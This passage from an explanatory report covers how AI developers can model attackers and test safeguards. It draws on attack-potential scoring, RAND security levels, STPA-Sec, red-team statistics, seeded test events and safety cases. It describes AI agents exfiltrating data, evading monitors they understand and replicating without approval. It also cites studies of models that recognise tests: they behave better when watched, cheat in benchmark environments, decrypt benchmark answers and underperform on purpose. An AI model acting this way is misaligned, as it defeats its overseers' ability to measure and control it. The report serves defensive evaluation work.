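The manual divides total scores into bands of attack potential: up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. The original attack scores 21, so it requires High potential. If the evaluator finds no easier attack, the terminal resists attackers with Moderate potential, so it would pass if the manufacturer had claimed Moderate resistance but fail if it had claimed High. With the published tool, an attack on the same flaw scores 8, so the terminal fails at every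 level of the standard.

An AI company could score successful attacks on its safeguards in a similar way. Time and expertise would mean roughly what they do now. Knowledge of the product could mean knowing what the filters look for, and access could mean how many accounts the attacker loses to bans. The score would help the company compare a flaw that any customer could exploit in an afternoon with one that would take an expert a month.

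The company would have to work out its own point values, though. According to the manual, its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. Certifiers have already made such adjustments. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, scores the number of devices an attacker needs separately from the time available for the attack, while the Common Criteria combine the two. The international standards body ISO (2026) published a new edition of the evaluation method in May 2026.

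Adding points can also mislead because one flaw may make another easier to exploit, even if each needs a highly capable attacker on its own. Common Criteria evaluators therefore have to consider combinations of flaws as well as each flaw's score. The factors can also partly replace one another. An attacker with better equipment may need less time, so the evaluator has to look for the combination of factors with the lowest total, much as the analyst of an attack tree looks for the branch that is easiest for the attacker.

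### RAND's security levels for model weights

The closest equivalent for AI companies concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to protect against a more capable class of operation than the last. The figures in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

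| Level | Operations that the system should be able to thwart | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
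| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and taking over a building by force. The experts helped estimate how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defense against an attack belongs at the lowest security level where some attacker scores above 1. For example, if only the two most capable classes can carry out an attack, a company doesn't need to defend against it until SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks were of this kind.

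The recommended measures become more demanding at each level. At SL2, outsiders review the company's security. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team tests the defences, including against attacks by insiders. At SL4, hardware limits how quickly data can leave the system. Anthropic and other developers refer to RAND's levels in their frameworks.

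Attacker classes are reusable because they don't depend on what the attacker wants to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five levels of attacker capacity to the techniques developers use to build models. A person can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, so limits on copying large files offer little protection. The report lists 44 kinds of attack. It calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the protection likely to be necessary against a given attacker without specifying which attacker a company should defend against.

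The evidence is weakest for the most capable attackers. The experts agreed much more about the first three classes than about the last two, and many said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that its estimates may therefore be too low. A company also can't hire 1,000 people and give them $1 billion to test its defences. It can give a smaller team some of the advantages a state would have to work for, such as the system's design, its source code or an employee's access, but someone then has to judge how much work this saves the team.

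RAND presented its measures as information for security teams, not as a complete standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published the first version of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It describes a system at that level as one that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers, a much weaker claim than the high assurance required of a nuclear plant.

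A class describes an attacker's strength but not the number of attackers. RAND's scores apply to a single operation. If each operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent operations have a 65% chance of at least one success. A company that attracts many attackers may therefore need stronger security than it would need against its most capable attacker alone.

### When the chosen attacker is the wrong one

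A design basis threat is partly a budget decision. The IAEA acknowledges that caution tends to raise the assumed abilities of attackers, while cost–benefit considerations may lower them. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found the NRC's process generally logical, but also found that NRC staff had changed some draft recommendations, including on weapons, after hearing from the nuclear industry. This created the appearance that the NRC had considered what the industry could feasibly defend against rather than what attackers could do.

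The problem could extend beyond civilian reactors. The Departments of Energy and Defense also rely on some form of design basis threat, according to NPPP (2013), a nuclear policy project at the University of Texas at Austin.

Defenders of the method can reply that every security system has a budget, and that writing down the assumed attacker at least lets a regulator see which threats that budget covers and which it doesn't. The IAEA also expects the government to set a level of attacker capability above which the government, not the operator, is mainly responsible for the defence. The NRC's rule, for instance, covers vehicles on land and water but doesn't mention aircraft. A plant doesn't have to shoot down an airliner, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), a separate 2009 rule requires it to have procedures for responding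 to aircraft threats.

This reply is less convincing for AI companies. A developer can decide to defend its weights against criminals but not against intelligence services, and no government automatically defends them against the attackers it leaves out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's levels, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Until such an arrangement exists, a developer that defends only against a lower class of attacker should at least state that nobody is defending against the higher classes.

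The assumed attacker can also lag behind real ones. Before September 2001, the NRC's design basis threat reportedly consisted of three outside attackers and one insider. The 11 September attacks involved 19 hijackers in four teams. A plant could have passed every exercise in 2001 and still have been unprepared for an attack of that size. In April 2003, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger threat, and it finished revising its public rule in March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks.

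The IAEA tries to reduce this lag. It warns that defences designed only for known threats may fail against future ones, and tells governments to consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated. It suggests reviewing the threat regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an event that changes it. For new facilities, a government may choose to assume a stronger attacker than the current evidence suggests, because strengthening a finished building can be expensive. AI developers have the same choice when they build a data centre, though they would need to review the threat much more often.

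AI progress can make an attacker class out of date even if its definition stays the same. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. RAND's second class will still be one person with several weeks and $10,000, but that person will be able to do more with the money. The attack on the payment terminal fell from 21 points to 8 because someone published a tool. A model that could write the tool on request would lower the score just as much, even if nobody had published it.

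RAND's classes are harder to apply to an AI system that acts on its own, because RAND defines them by people, months and dollars. A thousand copies of an AI agent might together cost less than one criminal, do the work of a large team, and already have an employee's access to the company's computers. Common Criteria scores have a similar problem. Suppose a flaw scores 21 points for difficulty of attack, 11 of them because the attacker needs critical information that only a few employees have. If the agent helps maintain the system and already has that information, the score drops to 10 and the flaw moves from the High band to Enhanced-Basic.

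Developers can use the same method with different attributes. The IAEA defines adversaries by what they can do, and RAND says that the definition of each class overrides its title. For an AI system, the developer could specify the number of copies, their computing budget, their tools and permissions, what they know about the safeguards, and the abilities they have shown in tests. The developer would need to take new measurements for every model, and the class would be unreliable if the tests missed some of what the model could do.

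### Specifying what must never happen

A developer that can't describe the attacker may still know which losses would be unacceptable. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to prevent accidents. Its central idea is that accidents happen when a system fails to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even if no component breaks. William Young and Leveson extended the method to deliberate attacks in *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (2013), calling the extension STPA-Sec.

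The analyst first lists the losses that the people responsible for the system will not accept, such as deaths or destroyed equipment. The analyst then lists the hazardous states, which are conditions of the system that can lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances, and turns each one into a constraint that the system must always satisfy. The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The analyst uses this diagram to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazardous state in a particular situation. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause those commands, including an attacker.

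Young and Leveson illustrated the method in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014) with Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The loss was damage to the centrifuges, and the hazardous state was centrifuges spinning too fast. The constraint was that they must never exceed a maximum speed. The unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at that maximum.

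An operator might order a centrifuge to spin too fast by mistake, because a faulty sensor reports too low a speed, or because an attacker has falsified the reading. In all three cases, a mechanical device that limits the speed would prevent the damage. Engineers can install this device without having heard of Stuxnet, and they can test it by ordering a centrifuge to exceed the limit and measuring what happens.

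STPA makes the search for unsafe control actions systematic by asking four questions about every command. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software, and a monitoring program can block any transfer of data to the outside. The constraint is that confidential data must never leave without a person's approval. The command "block the transfer" can be unsafe in four ways:

- **The monitor doesn't give the command when it should.** Confidential data leave the company.
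- **It gives the command when it shouldn't.** It blocks an urgent warning that the agent is sending to an outside security team.
- **It gives the command at the wrong time.** It blocks the transfer after most of the data have left.
- **It ends the command too soon.** It lifts the block before anyone has reviewed the transfer.

A company that thought only about detection would probably test for the first failure and might overlook the other three. A tester can check all four with harmless marked files. The tests don't depend on whether an outsider has taken control of the agent, the agent is pursuing a goal of its own, or it has misunderstood an instruction.

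*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a similar case. It used the scenario in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI company deploys an agent internally and has to prevent it from sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius listed unsafe control actions, selected some, and worked out how each of those could occur if nobody prevented it.

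The analysis identified causes that Mylius argues a less structured method could miss. It also let a reader trace each cause back through the unsafe control action to the loss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, either to supplement them or to check for gaps. Because the method breaks the work into regular steps, language models could do more of it, leaving less for human experts. But the deployment was hypothetical, so nobody could compare the identified causes with a record of real failures. The study therefore supports using STPA to find things to test, but is much weaker evidence that a company using it would have fewer incidents.

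### What constraints leave open

Somebody still has to list the losses, because the analysis produces no constraint to prevent a loss that nobody thought of. Supporters of STPA can reply that this list is much shorter than a list of attacks, and that the people responsible for a system usually know which losses would be unacceptable. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes for a similar reason. The reply works well for a centrifuge or a file of confidential data, but less well where people disagree about whether something is a loss.

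The developer must also be able to control whether the state it wants to prevent occurs. It can limit what an agent sends from the company's own computers, but it can't enforce a constraint on a copy of the model that someone else is running, or on what a person does after reading the model's answer. Constraints are therefore most useful where the developer, or someone willing to cooperate, controls the last step before the loss.

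An attacker may also attack the constraint itself. A mechanical limit stops a false command, but an insider with tools could remove the limit. Similarly, a monitor that blocks ordinary transfers in a test may not block an agent that knows how the monitor works. Testers have a definite constraint to check, but they still need an attacker class to decide how much effort to put into breaking it. Developers can reduce their dependence on that choice by enforcing the constraint with something the attacker can't reach, such as separate hardware.

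STPA doesn't estimate probabilities either, so a company may end up with hundreds of unsafe control actions and no figures for ranking them. Leveson considers the lack of probabilities an advantage, because estimates for software errors and human decisions often have little basis. A company with a limited budget must still choose what to fix first. It can start with the problems that lead to the worst losses or with measures that prevent many problems at once, but STPA doesn't supply these priorities.

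### Planning for a range of attackers

Military planners have a related method for choosing what to buy when they don't know whom they will fight. After the Cold War, the US Department of Defense based much of its planning on a few specific wars, such as a North Korean invasion of South Korea. Paul Davis, a defence analyst at RAND, argued that forces designed for one detailed scenario might do badly if the real war differed from it. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), he recommended planning for capabilities that would be useful in a wide range of circumstances, while working within a budget.

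Planners start with a mission, such as stopping an invading army before it reaches a city. They then identify the conditions that could affect the result, including the warning time, the size and speed of the invading force, and how well the defenders' weapons work. They vary all of these conditions and calculate where each possible set of defending forces succeeds or fails. They can then look for a set that does reasonably well across most of the range, and compare the costs of covering more of it.

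An AI company could test a safeguard in the same way. If it doesn't know who will try to misuse its assistant, it could vary the time an attacker has (one day, one week or two months), the number of accounts (1, 20 or 500) and whether an employee helps. This gives 18 combinations. Suppose the safeguard holds in 12 of them and fails in the six that involve 500 accounts. The company then knows it should make large numbers of accounts harder to open, even without knowing which attacker is most likely. The result doesn't mean that the safeguard would stop two-thirds of real attacks, because the 18 combinations may not be equally common.

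Davis didn't suggest ignoring known enemies, and specific scenarios are still useful as test cases within the range. The method also still requires someone to make choices about the attacker, including which three conditions to use and where to end the range, here at 500 accounts and two months. If the important difference is whether the attacker has its own AI model, all 18 tests may miss it. Testing a range also takes more resources than testing a single case, so a small developer may have to choose fewer values or simulate some of the combinations.

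### Which approach fits which gap

The best approach depends on which of the five parts of a threat description is missing.

| Missing part | Suitable approach | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Constraints from STPA-Sec | Which losses are unacceptable |
| Resources | An attacker class, or a range of classes if the developer can't justify one | Where the defence stops, and who is responsible beyond that point |
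| Steps | STPA's control structure and its four questions | Whether the diagram includes everyone and everything that can give a command |
| Outcome | None of these methods | What would count as harm |
| Level | Attack potential scoring, but only for how much effort the safeguard must withstand | How much harm is too much |

For autonomous replication, a developer can write a constraint that no copy of the model may run on a computer the company has not approved. It can do this without determining how a model might escape or whether a person would help it. It can then choose an attacker class to decide how hard testers should try to break the constraint. For superhuman persuasion, the threat description lacks an outcome to prevent. A developer could choose an attacker with $1 million and six months, but its testers would still not know what that attacker had to achieve for the safeguard to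 fail.

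## What can a test result show about a safeguard?

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and the safeguard stops them all. It may still be imperfect. If it lets through one attempt in 1,000, it has a 74% chance of stopping 300 in a row. But the tester can calculate from this result how high the safeguard's failure rate could plausibly be.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

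(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a safeguard doesn't fail in any of 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a run with no failures would have been less than 5% likely. The probability that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons who reported operations without complications. After 50 uneventful operations, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

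*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the failure rate. That is informative about common failures, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts still has a 59% chance of passing the whole benchmark. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur wants developers to publish the bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful answers.

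The trials also have to be independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts written from one template. If *n* prompts are divided into groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the benchmark contains roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent prompts. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.3%.

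What a test result shows also depends on what the tester counts. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this supports an estimate per prompt but not per answer, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer would be more useful because users receive individual answers.

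### The cost of incomplete coverage

The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose the tested scenarios represent 90% of real harmful attempts, and nobody knows how the safeguard would handle the other 10%. In the worst case, all of those succeed. The upper bound for real attempts is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

With ten times as many tests, the bound for the covered attempts falls to 0.1%, but the overall bound falls only to about 10.1%. The table gives the overall bound for other levels of coverage.

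| Share of real attempts covered | After 300 clean tests | After 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

If the tests cover 90% of attempts, adding scenarios for half of the rest would lower the bound to about 6%, provided the new scenarios also produced a clean result. Running 2,700 more tests of the existing kind would lower it far less.

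This calculation shows how much a vague threat description can weaken a test result. A tester can at least argue for a coverage figure when the threat is well described, but nobody can say whether tests for superhuman persuasion cover 90% of real attempts or 9%. At 9%, the bound after 300 clean tests is 91%.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every untested attempt succeeds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same approach for critical software, which is to estimate the probability that an assumption holds and count the system as failing whenever it doesn't. A developer with evidence that fewer untested attempts would succeed can use a lower figure than 100%. If it could show that at most 20% would succeed, the bound would be 2.9%.

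Evidence about coverage is scarce. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because they are supposed to resemble attacks and the queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare the benchmarks with instead.

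Coverage can also change after the test. If attackers discover that the safeguard handles one kind of request badly, they will make more requests of that kind. Test scenarios that represented 90% of attempts in January might represent 40% in June, even if the model and the safeguard haven't changed.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures would be so harmful that even one in a million would be too many. Littlewood and Strigini studied this problem for aircraft, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they calculated, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. The observer would therefore need to have seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, for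 even a 50% chance of another billion.

A good track record gives only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, and the observer again has no other information, the probability of success in the next project is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). An AI company whose safeguards had worked for eight models could therefore claim, from its record alone, at most a 90% probability of success with the ninth. The calculation also assumes that the ninth model resembles the others.

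Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what a tester can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment then became more important. AI developers have this problem when they use a program to grade answers. If the grader misses one in five harmful answers at random, the developer can correct for it by raising a bound of 1% to 1.25%. But more tests won't reveal the mistake if the grader always misses one type of harmful answer.

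One way around the problem is to depend less on a single piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

### Layers with a shared weakness

AI developers also combine safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful attempts and a monitor behind it also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful attempts get past both.

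Now suppose that 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that the filter and the monitor share, so both miss all of these. To have an overall miss rate of 10%, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attempts. The share that gets past both is:

5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% ≈ 5.3%

The monitor has cut the failure rate roughly in half instead of by a factor of ten. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would still leave the rate at about 5%.

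Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in software that runs several versions of a program, written by different teams, so that one can compensate for another's mistakes. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Teams made similar mistakes. Some inputs were also harder than others, so when one version failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on it. AI safeguards could share weaknesses for the same reasons, especially if developers train them on the same examples.

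A tester can measure the overlap by sending the attempts that got past the filter on to the monitor. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts pass the filter, about 10 of them should also pass the monitor when the failures are independent, compared with about 53 with the shared weakness in this example. Multiplying the results of two separate tests would hide the difference. Separate tests are still useful for finding which layer is at fault. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only by testing a variant with the biological classifiers switched off.

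### Measuring the effort to defeat a safeguard

The zero-failure bound works badly for red-teaming because a skilled attacker learns from each failed attempt. The next attempt is different and perhaps more likely to succeed, so the attempts are neither independent nor equally difficult. Once one succeeds, the attacker can often repeat it or share the method. A failure rate measured the day before is then a poor guide to the next hundred attempts.

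Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes 100 attempts and adjusts each one based on the last. A hundred independent failures would give an upper bound of about 3%, while one failed campaign gives a bound of 95%. Even five failed campaigns by separate teams give a bound of 45%.

A more useful measure is how many hours or how much money a capable team needs to find a way past the safeguard. Suppose one red team succeeds after 30 hours, another after 70, and a third gives up after 100. The developer should report all three results, including the last as "more than 100 hours", but should base its claim on the 30-hour result, because real attackers can copy whoever succeeds first.

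Testers can also compare effort with an attacker's resources, as the company in the mass-fraud example did when it compared the cost of misusing its assistant with a criminal group's budget. A 2% success rate doesn't allow this comparison, since an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts for a few dollars may be satisfied with 2%.

The developer should report separately how much effort it takes to repeat a successful attack and what the model can still do for the attacker afterwards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards and how models perform when they do. It also recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

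A poor red team makes a safeguard look strong on this measure. The developer can check for this by having the team attack a safeguard that the developer knows is weak. Suppose a team defeats weak safeguards in 90% of its campaigns and strong ones in 10%. If a developer thinks its own safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong, one failed campaign lowers the probability that it is weak from 50% to 10%. If the team instead defeats strong safeguards in 85% of its campaigns, the probability falls only to 40%. Kaur argues that a red team's success rate is therefore uninformative on its own. AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as the known weak case, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against these models.

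### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of dangerous abilities give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may still have it if the testers did not find the right tools, instructions or additional training. So a failed test does not establish that a model needs few safeguards, though developers sometimes argue that it does.

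They give an example from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of software flaws of a particular type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer that chose its safeguards based on the 5% result would have badly underestimated the model.

In 2026, METR still could not establish an upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). METR also considered trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

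Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testing might work for misuse if testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. The testers could then find what attackers could get the model to do, even if they missed other abilities. A developer can help them by providing versions without safety training, but must then stop attackers from stealing the model and gaining the same advantage. This approach is much less helpful for an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had drawn out. It also fails if attackers use a pathway that the testers never considered.

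Kaur is more optimistic about testing, but the two positions are compatible. A clean benchmark result can put an upper bound on how often a model produces harm under the test conditions. It provides almost no evidence about whether some other procedure could make the model produce that harm. A developer therefore has to state whether it is making a claim about how often the harm occurs under those conditions or about whether the harm can be produced at all.

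### Models that recognise a test

A test also loses value if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by Willison (2025). The tests were many variants of three extreme scenarios. The model had often said it thought they were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator has also declined to assess a model's alignment for this reason.

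Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being in a test and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

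peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Anthropic models in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

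Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in the written reasoning of several openly available models. This had at most a small effect on the models' answers. But a model may recognise a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and real ones produced different internal activity in all six models it examined, though this doesn't prove that the models act on the difference.

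*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, so a reader can't use the 43% to correct the audit results.

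A model that recognises a test may score too low or too high, depending on the test. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that models told about the evaluation distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but underperformed slightly more on tasks where underperforming looked like the safe choice. A test of dangerous abilities may therefore underestimate them. Recognition can also inflate a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

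The evidence doesn't support a standard way to correct the results when a model recognises that it is being tested. Testers can still treat bad behaviour in a recognised test as a warning and give good behaviour less weight. The problem is greatest for safeguards that depend on how the model chooses to act, such as refusals, and smaller for a separate filter that applies the same rule to every request. Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool the institute built for this purpose, which simulates realistic deployments.

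### False alarms

Testers also need to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate uses that the safeguard blocks or flags. The zero-failure bound works here too. To support the limit of 1 interruption in 200 legitimate conversations from the fraud example, a tester would need about 600 legitimate conversations without an interruption.

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a monitoring team when real attacks are rare. Suppose a company has a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the others. Reviewers receive 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. If they have time to read only 1,000 alerts chosen at random, they will see about nine of the harmful sessions, so the company detects about 9% of them even though its monitor catches 95%.

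Developers can usually catch more harmful requests by accepting more false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified triggers, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin in cybersecurity while the company worked to reduce false alarms.

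Because of this trade-off, a developer should measure missed attacks and false alarms at the same setting. Otherwise it could report the detection rate of a strict setting and the false-alarm rate of a lenient one, even though no single setting achieves both. GovAI recommends that companies report false alarms on harmless prompts alongside performance on shared benchmarks, with a breakdown by type of biological risk.

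### Test designs that give stronger evidence

Clymer and colleagues advise hiding test scenarios from a safeguard's engineers. This lets developers learn more from the same number of tests, because testers can compare results on the hidden scenarios with results on familiar ones. If 1% of attempts to get past the safeguard succeed in the familiar scenarios and 12% succeed in the hidden ones, the 1% is a poor guide to real use. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such scenarios under controlled access. Each use may reveal something about the scenarios, so these bodies also need to replace them.

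Testers who know nothing about the defences can show how long an outsider would need to get past them. Testers who receive a full description can find more weaknesses in the same time. A developer can use both groups and compare how long they take. If the uninformed team needs 80 hours and the informed team needs six, much of the protection depends on secrecy, and a leak could reduce the time an outsider needs to about six hours.

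A test result also depends on whether the defenders know about the test. Guards at American nuclear plants learn the date of a mock attack in advance, and an AI company's reviewers would probably also be more alert on a day when they expected a test. The company can avoid this by adding harmless imitations of misuse, called seeded test events, to its live traffic without telling the reviewers. A few people keep a separate list of the events and record which ones the monitoring system flags, how quickly staff respond, and whether the response is correct. They also step in before anyone reports a test account to the police.

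If staff catch all of 60 independent seeded events, the upper bound on the miss rate for events like these is about 5%. Seeds can also help estimate how much real misuse staff miss. Suppose staff catch 80 of 100 seeds and find 40 real incidents in the same period. If real incidents are as easy to catch as the seeds, there were about 50, and staff missed about ten.

Real incidents may be harder to catch than seeds, because designers can imitate only the kinds of misuse they have thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. The company can reduce both problems by basing new seeds on recent incidents and having outsiders design some of them.

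## How is test evidence turned into a judgement that the risk is low enough?

Suppose a red team needs 70 hours to find a way past a safeguard. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs to know how long attackers are willing to spend, how many there are and how much harm each could do. The AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asks what developers should measure about a safeguard and what result is good enough for a given level of risk.

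Engineers in other industries answer such questions with a safety case. They start with one main claim, break it into smaller claims, and support the smallest ones with evidence. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and engineers have since applied it to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

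Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, published their worked example for an AI assistant in May 2025. Without safeguards, the assistant in the example could meaningfully help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the hypothetical developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer argues that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, *T*, which it expresses as an expected amount of harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

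### Measuring the attacker's effort

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the attack. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil as many of these requests as possible, in any order. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

The shape of this curve shows how much time went into finding a method and how much went into each later request. These correspond to the two kinds of spending in the mass-fraud example.

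Some safeguards, such as account bans, are easier to test separately. If the developer banned red-team accounts during the main test, members would spend much of their time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling members when they would have lost an account and adding time to their score instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If opening a new account takes six hours and a member would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 30 hours.

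The developer in the example also updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered ways around them. A red-team member who has found a working method could finish the whole list of requests before the next update, but a real attacker would have to carry out the other steps of the attack between requests. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. This schedule is fair only if a novice could not use more than three answers a day.

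Financial incentives can also distort the curve. Red-team members who own shares in the company may prefer not to find a flaw that delays a release. Clymer and colleagues would exclude them, pay contractors a bonus for success, and drop contractors who do much worse than the others.

### From effort to expected harm

The developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. It then uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model to estimate how much harm this extra time prevents. The model has four other main inputs:

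- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year;
- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt;
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend;
- *p*(*t*), the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds.

The expected harm per year is:

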